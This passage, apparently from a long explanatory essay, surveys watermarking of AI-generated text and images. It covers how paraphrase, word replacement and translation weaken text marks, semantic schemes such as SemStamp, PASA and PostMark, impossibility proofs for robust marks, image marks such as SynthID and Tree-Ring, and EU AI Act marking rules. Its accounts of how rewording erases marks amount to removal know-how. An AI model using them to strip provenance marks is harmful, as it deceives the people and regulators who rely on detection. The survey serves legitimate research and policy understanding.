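With a window of four and 10% of tokens changed, about 59% of positions (0.9⁵) stay intact. The other 41% score like unmarked text, adding noise but no evidence, so the marked text's lead over unmarked text shrinks to 59%. Since the lead in standard deviations grows with the square root of length, the detector needs 1/0.59², or 2.9 times, as much text to restore it. The table gives the share of intact positions, with the extra text needed in brackets.

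| Tokens changed | No window (one fixed list) | Window of one | Window of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% (1.2 times) | 81% (1.5 times) | 59% (2.9 times) |
| 25% | 75% (1.8 times) | 56% (3.2 times) | 24% (18 times) |
| 50% | 50% (4 times) | 25% (16 times) | 3% (about 1,000 times) |

Replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms cut textGrain's detection rate from 92% to 17%, roughly the drop this formula gives for a window of two or three tokens.

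Real edits tend to come in clumps, which damage the mark less than scattered edits do. In a passage of 100 tokens, rewriting ten in a row spoils about 14 scores, while changing 10% at random spoils about 41. An editor who replaces one whole sentence leaves most of the mark in the other sentences intact.

Rewording usually leaves some trace of the mark, because names, technical terms and stock phrases tend to survive. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate how much text a detector then needs. If the share of green tokens in a reworded text is γ(1 + ε) instead of γ, the average score reaches *z* after

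*T* = *z*²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

tokens. With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of 4, a text that is 50% green needs 48 tokens. At 30% green it needs 1,200, and at 26% it needs 30,000. So a faint trace is enough to identify a book but not an essay.

### Detection after paraphrase and translation

Ai and He (2026), in *PASA*, compared several marks on news-like text from open models. In one test, another language model replaced a large share of the tokens, 30% or 50%, with words that fitted the context. In the others, the paraphrasing program DIPPER reworded the whole text, with or without heavy reordering. PASA is their own scheme, which uses the meanings of words. These are the detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

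| Mark | Unedited | Words replaced | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.5% | 68.0% | 47.5% | 31.0% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' long key | 100% | 87.0% | 40.5% | 11.5% |
| PASA | 100% | 80.4% | 59.0% | 53.8% |

The long-key scheme has no seed window, so replacing a word spoils only that word's score. This makes it the most robust of the three schemes when words are replaced one for one. But its detector has to align the text with the key, and reordering the text breaks that alignment. Reordering does less damage to a green list, because moving a sentence disturbs only the few windows at its edges.

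The models and the paraphraser in this test all date from 2023, and a chatbot's answers leave less room for a mark than news-like text does. In *PostMark*, Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024) show how much this difference in room matters. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts for each setting, sentence by sentence. One set came from Llama-3-8B, a model that simply continues text, with an average entropy of 3.6 bits per token. The other came from the version Meta trained to follow instructions, which averaged 1.6 bits. The table gives detection rates before and after the paraphrase, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

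| Mark | Plain model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's rule | 99.8% → 36.6% | 99.6% → 4.8% |
| Long key | 97.3% → 73.3% | 47.8% → 2.2% |
| Green list | 100% → 74.8% | 98.2% → 21.6% |
| One fixed green list | 99.8% → 93.4% | 99.6% → 41.4% |
| PostMark | 99.7% → 63.5% | 99.4% → 46.4% |

The drop in detection for Aaronson's rule is the most relevant to the companies' marks, which also use keyed draws that preserve the model's probabilities on average. The detector found the mark in nearly every answer from the instruction-following model before the paraphrase, but in only one in 20 afterwards. Chang and colleagues found excessive repetition both in texts marked with Aaronson's rule and in those marked with the fixed list, whose results otherwise look impressive.

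The older reliability study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used a green list with a one-token window and had GPT-3.5 and DIPPER paraphrase the texts. They mostly reported the AUC, the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. It stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600. However, a detector can have a high AUC and a modest detection rate. In Ai and He's test, the green list had an AUC of 0.90 after paraphrase, yet the detector found fewer than half of the texts at a false positive rate of 1%. GPT-3.5 also tended to summarise long passages, sometimes cutting them by more than half, so shortening removed evidence of the mark as well as rewording.

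Kirchenbauer and colleagues also recruited 14 graduate students to paraphrase marked answers, trying to remove the mark while keeping the length and meaning. The best could win a $100 gift certificate. The students weakened the mark more than either program did, but the detector could still identify their texts after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. That is around 600 words, longer than many chatbot answers, and some texts would need more.

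Translation does even more damage to a mark in the words, because it replaces nearly every token. Names and numbers may carry over, but the words in their windows change. Chang and colleagues list translation, paraphrase and cropping among the changes that make existing marks less effective. A mark can survive translation only if it depends on something both versions share, most obviously the meaning.

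### Redrawing sentences until the meaning fits

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*, put the mark in the meaning of whole sentences. A neural network called a sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The scheme works as follows:

1. Three secret random planes cut the space of vectors into 2³ = 8 regions.
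2. The region of the previous sentence seeds a random choice of two allowed regions. The other six are blocked.
3. The model writes the next sentence in the ordinary way.
4. If the sentence lands in a blocked region, or too close to one of the planes, the software discards it and the model tries again. After a set number of failures, the software keeps the last attempt.

The detector counts the sentences whose vectors fall in allowed regions and applies the same *z* formula as for green words, with γ = 0.25. Rewording "The tenant must give notice in writing" as "Notice from the tenant has to be in writing" changes most of the tokens but should leave the vector in the same region. The gap that the software leaves around each plane lets the vector shift slightly without crossing the plane.

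After GPT-3.5 had paraphrased texts of about 200 tokens, SemStamp detected 33.9% of the news texts, 55.0% of the book summaries and 47.5% of the Reddit posts, at a false positive rate of 1%. A green list detected only 17.4%, 17.2% and 27.3%.

A text has far fewer sentences than tokens, so the detector has less evidence to work with. By chance, a quarter of unmarked sentences land in allowed regions. To keep the false positive rate below 1%, the detector has to find at least seven sentences out of ten in allowed regions. It can never identify a text of only three sentences, since all three would land in allowed regions by chance once in 64 texts. The edit-loss formula also applies here, with sentences in place of tokens. The detector uses the region of each sentence to work out which regions are allowed for the next. If 80% of sentences keep their region after a paraphrase, only 64% both keep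 their own and follow a sentence that kept its region. Because each sentence depends on the one before, SemStamp doesn't withstand the reordering of sentences, and it works less well when human writing surrounds the marked text.

The method is also slow. Two of the eight regions are allowed, so a sentence should take about four attempts, but the gap around the planes raises the average to 13.8. Generation took 20.9 times as long as without the mark. A company could generate the candidate sentences in parallel to save time, but would still have to pay for the computation.

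Random planes can also separate sentences that mean nearly the same thing. *k*-SemStamp (2024) instead finds natural clusters of meaning in a collection of texts from the relevant field and uses those as regions, which improves both robustness and speed. Chang and colleagues compiled a comparison for news texts from the small model OPT-1.3B. After paraphrase, the detection rate was 33.9% for SemStamp, 55.5% for *k*-SemStamp, 40.8% for an ordinary green list that they had tuned for robustness, and 77.2% for a fixed list. The advantage of sentence-level marks therefore depends a good deal on which method they are compared with.

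### Choosing words by the meaning of the text

*A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the green list but derives it from the meaning of the preceding text instead of the exact words. An encoder turns everything written so far into a vector, and a small trained network converts the vector into a value for every word in the vocabulary, nearly always close to +1 or −1. The software multiplies these values by δ and adds them to the model's raw scores, so words with values near +1 are in effect green. The detector recomputes the values for the words in the text and checks whether their average is clearly above zero.

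The network learns to give similar lists for similar meanings and quite different lists for different ones. Replacing "cold" with "chilly" barely moves the vector, so the lists for later words hardly change. Training also pushes the network to favour each word about as often as it disfavours it, so an outsider can't find the green words just by counting common words.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite watermarked 200-token texts from LLaMA-7B. Their detector still found the watermark in 74% of the rewritten texts, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detection rates for three green-list watermarks with successively wider windows were 59%, 53.5% and 22.5%. Generating 200 tokens took 7.23 seconds with Liu and colleagues' watermark and 5.76 seconds without it. Running the encoder in parallel with the language model reduced the watermarked time to 5.81 seconds.

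This scheme gives up one of the main advantages of a keyed mark. The lists come from a trained network, so nothing guarantees that unmarked text will average zero. Liu and colleagues warn that the average may not be zero for kinds of text unlike the training data. A company would have to measure the false positive rate for each kind of text, as it would for a classifier.

In PASA, Ai and He sort the whole vocabulary into four groups by meaning and compute the seed from the groups of the preceding words. At each step the key usually determines the group, and the model draws a word from it using the words' original relative probabilities. A synonym tends to be in the same group as the word it replaces, so it often leaves the score and the later seeds unchanged. Generating 300 tokens took 13.35 seconds, compared with 12.93 without the mark. The detector needs a smaller language model that splits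 text into tokens the same way as the original.

As with ordinary windows, edits disrupt PASA's seeds more when the window is longer. When an editing model replaced half of the tokens, the detection rate was 72% with a window of three words and 15% with a window of eight. But four groups and a window of three allow only 4³ = 64 seeds, so each would appear about five times in a 300-token text. The scheme preserves each word's probability when averaged over keys, but under a company's single key the same few preferences would keep recurring. Ai and He acknowledge that too short a window may make the text less coherent.

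In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) combine a vector for the context with one for each candidate token, and scramble both with secret matrices. Because the signal varies smoothly with the vectors, it fades gradually as the meaning shifts. They report that the scheme is especially robust to translation and needs relatively little computation for a semantic mark. Text quality was competitive when the mark was weaker.

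Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, found that existing detectors perform much worse on short texts and after several paraphrases. Their detector measures how green words cluster within a text and how stable the pattern is across paraphrased versions. It raised the AUC by more than 10 to 15 percentage points over simple *z*-score thresholds and some trained detectors.

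### Adding words to a finished text

PostMark adds its mark after the model has finished writing, so someone without access to the model's probabilities can use it. An encoder turns the text into a vector, which the software compares with a secret table that assigns each of a large set of words the vector of a randomly chosen, unrelated document. The software takes the words with the closest vectors and keeps a list of those whose real meanings suit the text best. By default, the list is 12% as long as the text, or six words for a 50-word text. Another language model then rewrites the text to include these words. The detector computes the list again from the text it receives and checks how many of the words, or close synonyms, are present.

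The results depend much less on the original model's entropy, because the second model adds material to carry the mark. In texts by GPT-4, PostMark's detection rate after paraphrase was 59.4%. It fell to 20.8% when Chang and colleagues inserted half as many words, and rose to 98% when they raised the share of inserted words to 30%. But GPT-4 Turbo judged the marked text at least as good as the original in 84% of cases with the fewest insertions and only 55% with the most.

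The words PostMark adds can change what a text claims. In one example, a passage about an air force commander gained the new claim that his attention to detail was evident in every aspect of the unit's operations. Yet marked and unmarked texts had an average similarity of about 0.95 by the usual vector comparison. In 100 biographies by a Llama model, PostMark lowered the share of claims that Wikipedia supported from 40.2% to 37.3%. A green list lowered it to 37.8%, so PostMark is not unusual in this, though a green list isn't designed to add content. Two human readers, asked to highlight words that seemed out of place, found only 3% of the inserted ones.

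Every text also needs a second pass through a capable language model. Bahri and Wieting (2024), in *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, object that the marked texts are often much longer. Chang and colleagues expect PostMark, like other marks, to weaken under repeated paraphrasing or when the marked text is inside a long document written by a human.

### A mark that survives every rewording

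Ai and He prove a limit on what any semantic mark can achieve. Suppose that a distortion-free mark has to survive every change that keeps the meaning, and sort all possible texts into groups with the same meaning. If *P*(*k*) is the probability that the model writes a text in group *k*, and α is the highest false positive rate allowed, the lowest possible miss rate is

Σ max(*P*(*k*) − α, 0)

summed over the groups. This has the same form as He and colleagues' limit for unedited text, with meanings in place of individual texts.

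Suppose a question has one correct answer, which the model might word in 1,000 equally likely ways, and α is 1%. Each wording has a probability of 0.1%, so in theory a mark in the wording could always be detected in unedited text. But all 1,000 wordings mean the same thing, so a mark that had to survive any rewording would go undetected in at least 99% of the answers.

So a fully robust mark has to affect what the model says as well as how it says it. This is harmless in a story, where many plots would work, but a poor fit for the tenant's lease, where the author wants one particular meaning. SemStamp might discard a correct sentence about the notice period because it fell in a blocked region. Bahri and Wieting point out a related difficulty for schemes that generate several candidate texts and keep the one with the best score. If the score depends on meaning and the candidates all mean much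 the same, their scores will be similar and the mark will be weak.

### Whether any mark can resist a determined editor

Someone who wants an unmarked essay doesn't need the same essay in different words. Another essay that would get the same grade is just as useful. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, build an impossibility proof on this observation. They call a mark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without a significant loss of quality. A weak mark resists only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edits. Their argument has two premises:

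1. The person removing the mark can judge whether a changed answer is as good a response to the prompt as the original.
2. That person can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

If both hold, a remover can efficiently produce an answer that is at least as good as the original and almost certainly passes as unmarked. This works against every scheme, and the remover needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the mark works. It works because a detector with a low false positive rate must classify as unmarked nearly all good answers that have no connection with the key. After enough random changes, the new answer has no such connection, so the detector flags it no more often than human writing.

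Zhang and colleagues defend the first premise by arguing that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing it, so better models will make good judges. The second premise fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but then no mark is possible. It could also fail if good answers fell into separate groups that small changes couldn't connect. The proof assumes they don't, and it doesn't give the number of changes a real essay would need. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues erased the marks of three text schemes with only a slight loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4. The theorem also applies to images.

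Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't require a model as capable as the marked one, only the ability to recognise good answers and make small changes to them. This weakens an objection mentioned by Bahri and Wieting, that anyone with a model good enough to reword text well could use it to write the text.

In 2024, Christ, Gunn and colleagues proved in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that a mark can be made hard to remove if the remover knows less. They consider a model that anyone can download and alter. The mark is a small random number added to each token's bias, a fixed part of its raw score in the last layer of the network. These numbers form the detection key. To test a text, the detector adds up the numbers for all the distinct tokens in it. The total should be close to zero for unmarked text and positive for marked text, because the marked model produces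 tokens with positive numbers more often.

The *n* biases can be treated as a point in a space with *n* dimensions. Marking the model moves the point a certain distance in a secret direction. Someone who knew the original biases could move it straight back, but anyone else has to guess the direction, and a random step of length *L* moves the point only about *L*/√*n* along any particular line. Christ and colleagues prove that removing the mark without knowing the original biases requires changing them by nearly √*n* times as much as the mark did. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √*n* is about 224, and a change that large should ruin the model.

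In tests on two OPT models with answers of about 300 tokens, the strongest attack halved the detection rate only when it had reduced the quality score to 0 out of 100. Unmarked text scored about 60. The guarantee is narrower. It measures lost quality by distance from the original biases and, for detection from text, covers only attackers who change only those biases. It also needs long texts. At one moderate strength of the mark, an answer would need about 125 distinct tokens for the bound to be informative, and most answers in the experiments had fewer than 100.

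The two theorems are compatible because they make opposite assumptions about whether the remover can recognise good text. Zhang and colleagues assume that the remover can. Christ and colleagues assume that the remover is uncertain about what the ideal model would write, and they accept that a strong enough remover can erase any mark. Their result also protects the mark in the model, but a person who can judge and revise a finished answer may still remove the mark from that answer.

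For an ordinary essay, the first premise is now easy to meet, since anyone can ask a capable open model to grade the text. It is less certain in specialist work, where someone could erase the mark from a lease without noticing that the rewording had changed "must" to "may" and spoiled the lease.

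## Why images are easier to mark than text

Many people think text is much harder to watermark than images. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, gives the usual reasons: a digital image contains a lot of noise that the eye can't see, whereas people notice almost any change to a sentence, and rewording removes the mark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company added watermarks to images in May 2026, to audio in July and to text, for the European Union, in October. This order is weak evidence that text is harder to mark, because OpenAI added the text watermark to comply with EU law.

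The claim that text is harder to mark than images can mean that a mark is harder to hide in text, that text has room for fewer bits, or that editing is more likely to remove the mark. The evidence differs for each meaning and depends on how image marks work.

### Small changes to every pixel

A digital picture stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of these numbers. Nobody can see one of them change from 128 to 129, but a detector can add up the evidence from all of them.

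In a very simple scheme, the key assigns +1 or −1 to each colour value, and the software adds that number to the value. The detector subtracts the picture's average from every value, multiplies each result by its assigned +1 or −1, and adds up the products. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel. If the picture has 786,432 values that typically differ from the average by 50, the total has a standard deviation of 50 × √786,432, or about 44,300. The mark raises the total by 786,432, which is 17.7 standard deviations. Under Aaronson's rule, marking a text of 200 even choices between two words raises its score by only 7.1 standard deviations.

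This scheme fails as soon as someone crops a single row of pixels, because every value then meets the wrong sign. Newer methods avoid the problem by training two neural networks together. An encoder *f* takes a picture *x* and a payload *c* and returns a slightly altered picture, and a decoder *g* reads the payload back. During training, the software damages each marked picture with a random edit τ (tau), such as a crop or a rotation, before the decoder sees it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, write the goal as

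minimise the average of loss(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*, *c*))), *c*), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*, *c*)) ≤ ε

The loss is high when the decoder gets the payload wrong, *d* measures how different the two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The encoder learns to put the payload where the edits do little damage and people hardly notice it.

StegaStamp (Tancik and colleagues, 2020) hides 100 bits in a 400 by 400 pixel picture this way, but often leaves visible blurring. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) builds the mark into the image generator. It briefly retrains the last part of the generator, which turns the internal representation into pixels, so that every picture the generator produces contains the same signature.

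Google's SynthID-Image, first announced in August 2023, uses a separate encoder to mark pictures after a model has made them. Despite the name, it has little in common with SynthID-Text. Google wanted one mark for all its present and future image models, and a separate encoder doesn't depend on how any of them works. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026.

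Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit. They set each detector's threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the harshest edits. These are the detection rates at that strength for SynthID-O, StegaStamp and WAM, a method from Meta:

| Edit | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
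| Crops, rotations and other spatial changes | 99.97% | 76% | 15–16% |
| Combinations of edits | 98% | 56% | 27–28% |
| All 30 kinds | 99.7% | 83% | 67% |

Google ran this test on its own product and chose the edits, so the results may somewhat overstate SynthID-O's performance. The gap is still large, and StegaStamp's results show how much performance depends on the edits a developer trains for. One disadvantage of a trained decoder, compared with the keyed detectors for text, is that no formula gives its false positive rate. Google has to measure the rate on a collection of unmarked pictures and recalibrate if the pictures people submit change.

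### A pattern in the starting noise

Many image generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise, and a neural network removes a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture emerges. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, works on a compressed version of the picture. For a 512 by 512 image, its starting noise is 16,384 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. With a suitable procedure, the same noise and prompt always give the same picture.

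The process can also run approximately backwards, from the picture to its noise. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, found that this works well enough to read a mark, even without the prompt. Their method hides a pattern in the Fourier transform of the noise, which describes the noise as a sum of waves. The pattern is a set of rings around the centre, each with a constant value. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform, which leaves a ring unchanged, and shifting a picture changes only the phases of the waves. Wen and colleagues found that these properties largely carry over from the finished picture to the recovered noise.

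To test a picture, the detector recovers the noise, takes its Fourier transform *y* and compares it with the key *k* at the positions of the rings:

η = Σ |*k*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|² / σ²

Here σ² is the average of |*y*ᵢ|² at those positions. A small η (eta) means a close match. For an unmarked picture, the recovered noise follows a bell curve quite closely, so a standard formula gives the probability that a match at least this close would occur by chance.

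A fixed pattern makes the noise less random than the noise the model was trained on, which lowers the quality and variety of the pictures. Tree-Ring also carries no payload. A company could use a different pattern for each user, but according to *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), the detector can distinguish only a small number of patterns.

Gaussian Shading, by Yang and colleagues (2024), uses the key to decide which of the 16,384 numbers are positive and which are negative, and leaves their sizes random. Averaged over keys, each picture has the same distribution as an unmarked one. But Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, point out that a company uses one key for many pictures, so they all start with the same signs. The pictures for a given prompt then visibly resemble one another. Aaronson's rule has the same problem when a company reuses its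 key for text.

Gunn and colleagues solve this by drawing fresh signs for every picture from a pseudorandom code, whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. If the noise begins 0.8, −1.3, 0.2 and the codeword begins −, +, +, the model starts from −0.8, 1.3, 0.2. Unmarked noise has random signs too, so the marked noise looks normal. The detector recovers the noise from the picture, reads its signs and checks whether they are close to a codeword. The code tolerates errors, so the recovery need not be exact.

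Gunn and colleagues trained a neural network to detect the mark, using 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. On new pictures it did no better than guessing, though it learned to recognise every other mark they tried. Their practical settings don't fully meet the conditions of the proof, and they advise against relying on the scheme where undetectability is critical. *Reject and Report* (2026) puts a mark of this kind in the signs of the numbers and stores a summary of the picture's content in their sizes to help expose forgeries.

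### Whether text is a harder place to hide a mark

Goedecke's claim holds for finished work. An image encoder can make hundreds of thousands of tiny changes, such as raising a pixel value from 128 to 129. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so someone who marks a finished text has to make a few large changes, any of which might be as bad as replacing "must" with "may".

The concern that marking a text changes its meaning is much weaker when a language model marks its own answer as it writes. A reader who sees "overcast" has no version with "grey" to compare it with. Google's trial in Gemini and its side-by-side study found no sign that readers liked marked answers less, although neither could rule out rare errors of meaning.

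Gowal and colleagues tested whether viewers notice image marks by showing people 1,000 generated pictures, with or without a mark, and asking them to point out visible flaws. They collected 10,000 ratings for each method. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws and StegaStamp the most. Automatic quality measures were a poor guide to these ratings, since two methods that did well on them did badly with people. In stricter tests, Google's own team compared marked and unmarked versions side by side. The aim was for them to pick out the marked one only about half the time, as they would by guessing.

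Some images leave little room to hide a watermark. Logos with flat colours, black-and-white images, slow gradients and pixel art are all difficult to mark, and Rijo reports that Google leaves some of them unmarked, including nearly uniform images. Text has the same problem when the next word is almost certain, as "Mathematica" is after "Principia".

Text has an advantage when a company wants proof that the mark does no harm, because sampling rules such as Aaronson's provably preserve the model's exact probabilities on average over keys. An encoder such as SynthID-Image always alters the picture. Gunn and colleagues note that a mark added to a finished picture can't be undetectable without further assumptions, because anyone who has the original can compare the two. But the encoder leaves the variety of the pictures unchanged, while a mark in the sampling or the starting noise may change it.

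The proofs for text also guarantee less than they may seem to, since a scheme can preserve the model's probabilities on average over keys but change them under the key in use. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *SimpleMark* that if the probabilities stay exactly the same under every key, the text can't carry even one bit, because the words then have no connection with the key or the message. To measure how much change the average can hide, they generated 10,000 answers to each of ten prompts and looked at one token. BiMark and ArcMark, two payload schemes that preserve the average, shifted between 46% and 65% of the probability under the key in use. Kim and colleagues' own scheme caps the shift at a chosen level, such as 5%, for every key.

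This result doesn't rule out undetectable marks, because they change the probabilities under each key. Such marks suit images better than text because a diffusion model starts with 16,384 fresh random numbers however specific the prompt is, while a language model may have almost no choice of words. So text is harder to mark than images when the mark must be cryptographically undetectable, but it isn't generally harder when the aim is only to keep readers from noticing.

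### How many bits each medium can hold

Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, calculated how many hidden bits a picture could carry in theory. They limited visible damage by setting a minimum peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of the average size of the changes. A strict minimum of 42 decibels allows each colour value to move by about 2 levels out of 255. Each value then has five options, from −2 to +2, so it can store log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. For a 512 by 512 picture, this comes to about 1.8 million bits.

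A 200-token answer has 200 places for a mark, and the preceding words nearly determine many of the tokens. The instruction-following Llama model in the *PostMark* comparison averaged 1.6 bits of entropy per token, or 320 bits for 200 tokens. The plain model averaged 3.6 bits per token, or 720 in total. The picture's colour values therefore have thousands of times as much room for a mark as the text does. Even the signs of the starting noise, at one bit each, have about 50 times as much room as the instruction-following model's answer.

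Images are easier to mark mainly because software can alter much of a picture's surplus data without anyone noticing, whereas altering a predictable word usually produces a mistake. Goedecke attributes the difference to text being a compressed medium, which isn't quite right, because text is very predictable. Numbering the tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits, but the chatbot's choice contains only 1.6 bits of entropy. Pictures are predictable too. Petrov and colleagues cite a neural network that describes a 256 by 256 picture with 10,240 bits instead of the 1.57 million in the raw file.

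Text also has no starting noise that a detector can recover from the finished work. The software uses a random number to choose each token, but the token shows only which range that number fell in. An even choice between "grey" and "overcast" reveals one bit of the number, and a nearly certain word reveals almost nothing. Working out the ranges also requires running the model again with the prompt, as Kim and colleagues' main decoder does. The lack of recoverable noise can't be the main reason text holds less, though, because SynthID-Image doesn't use the starting noise either.

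The payloads of working systems for text and images are much closer together than the theoretical limits. Jiang and colleagues hid 36 and 54 bits in texts of 300 tokens, and the marked texts were about as fluent as unmarked ones, measured by perplexity. The table compares their results with those for images. Petrov and colleagues trained Chunky Seal, an enlarged version of an earlier Meta model, to show that larger payloads are possible.

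| Method | Size of the work | Payload | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 400 × 400 pixels | 100 bits | 85.0% after random edits |
| SynthID-O | 512 × 512 pixels | 136 bits | 99.6% after random edits |
| Chunky Seal | 256 × 256 pixels | 1,024 bits | 99.2% after mostly mild edits |
| MirrorMark | 300 tokens | 36 bits | 98.4%, unedited |
| MirrorMark | 300 tokens | 54 bits | 96.8%, unedited |

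If errors were independent, SynthID-O would recover the whole payload from 57% of edited pictures, and MirrorMark would recover 36 bits from 55% of unedited texts. The true figure for SynthID-O is probably higher, since badly damaged pictures likely account for most of its errors. Other text schemes do better; WeaveMark recovered 89% of 32-bit messages from 200 tokens. Gunn and colleagues' image mark holds 512 bits robustly, or about 2,500 if nobody edits the picture.

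A picture carries perhaps 4 to 30 times as many bits as a short text. Making the mark robust uses up most of a picture's capacity. Petrov and colleagues showed this with a plain grey 256 by 256 picture, in which a simple hand-made code stored 456,509 bits as long as nobody altered the picture. Their most cautious estimate of the capacity under the harshest crop they considered was 904 bits.

Petrov and colleagues also blame the design of current image networks. The earlier Meta model couldn't learn to put 1,024 bits into the grey picture, even without any edits, while a much simpler linear network learned to put in 2,048. In the early 2000s, Miller, Doërr and Cox, in *Applying Informed Coding and Embedding to Design a Robust, High Capacity Watermark*, put 1,380 bits into pictures of 240 by 368 pixels with a hand-designed code. Their watermark survived noise, blurring, contrast changes and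 compression, none of which move the pixels. Text schemes have less room for improvement. WeaveMark's 32 bits are about 4% of the 720 bits of entropy in a 200-token text by the plain Llama model, while SynthID-O's payload is less than 0.01% of the theoretical limit for a picture.

Length matters too, because people often share short passages. Stable Signature identified pictures cropped to a tenth of their content more than 90% of the time, at a false positive rate below one in a million. A tenth of a 512 by 512 picture still has about 79,000 colour values, while a tenth of a 200-token answer is only 20 tokens. If every one of those tokens were an even choice, the lead would still be only 2.2 standard deviations. So a typical answer does carry fewer bits than a typical picture. But a long report can carry more than a short answer. At WeaveMark's rate, about 1,000 tokens would hold as many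 bits as SynthID-O puts in a picture.

### What happens when people edit the work

Text has an advantage over images when people pass it on unedited. Copying and pasting a paragraph reproduces every character, so the detector sees exactly what the model wrote. Images often change unintentionally, because websites resize and compress them and users take screenshots. An image mark has to survive these changes to be usable.

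Text marks can also survive when other writing surrounds them. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, unmarked text made up 40% of a 400-token passage. Their best detector still found every mark at a false positive rate of 1% and read 93% of the payload bits correctly.

Rewording is far more damaging. After a program had paraphrased 400-token texts with 36-bit payloads, the best version of the scheme detected 58% of them and read only 54% of the bits correctly, when guessing would get 50%. At a stricter false positive rate, SynthID-O detected 99.7% of pictures after the harshest edits in Google's test, and it read 98% of the bits.

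However, these two tests measure different kinds of damage. A crop or a filter keeps most of the picture's original detail, whereas a paraphrase replaces most of the words. The closest equivalent for a picture is to have another model redraw it, which Gowal and colleagues list as a known threat to image marks. They say they made SynthID-Image robust against weak models of this kind, but they consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

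Other researchers have removed image marks with little visible damage. In Gunn and colleagues' experiments, one attack did this to Tree-Ring, but none of the ten kinds they tried could reliably remove Gunn and colleagues' own mark without a clear loss of quality. Heavy compression lowered that mark's detection rate to 94%, but it also visibly blurred the pictures. Those attacks date from 2024 or earlier, so better ones may exist now. The impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues also covers pictures, so no image mark is safe from every attack.

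Goedecke is right that text marks are easier to lose, but he overstates the contrast when he calls them trivial to remove "unlike image and video watermarks". People routinely reword text, and any capable chatbot will do it for them in seconds. Most people who share a picture only crop, compress or filter it, and the best image marks survive that. If people start having models redraw pictures as often as they reword text, image marks will lose much of this advantage.

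## What a detector's answer is worth in practice

Text watermarks spread slowly, even though workable methods existed by 2022. Google has watermarked Gemini's answers since 2024. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, found essentially no controversy over this, although Gemini now has a billion users.

The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* (2024), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, reported that OpenAI had a working watermark and detector for about a year but was divided over whether to release them. Some ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it marked their text. According to BTW Media, OpenAI's public reasons for holding back were that bad actors could easily bypass the mark and that it might discourage non-native English speakers from using AI as a writing aid. OpenAI had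 already shelved a classifier for AI-written text in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

A company that marks its text may lose customers to rivals that don't. This reason to wait became much weaker when the European Union made marking compulsory for everyone.

### What EU law asks of text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a form that machines can read. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

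The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission, signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the law, while other companies have to convince the authorities that their own measures are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November, the Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

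The Code treats text more leniently than other media. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that providers generally need at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, which can't carry metadata, needs only a watermark, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the drafters had discussed this threshold with major providers and that watermarking affects quality only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Detection is a stronger reason for a threshold than quality, since OpenAI's detector missed about a fifth of psychology passages even at 200 tokens.

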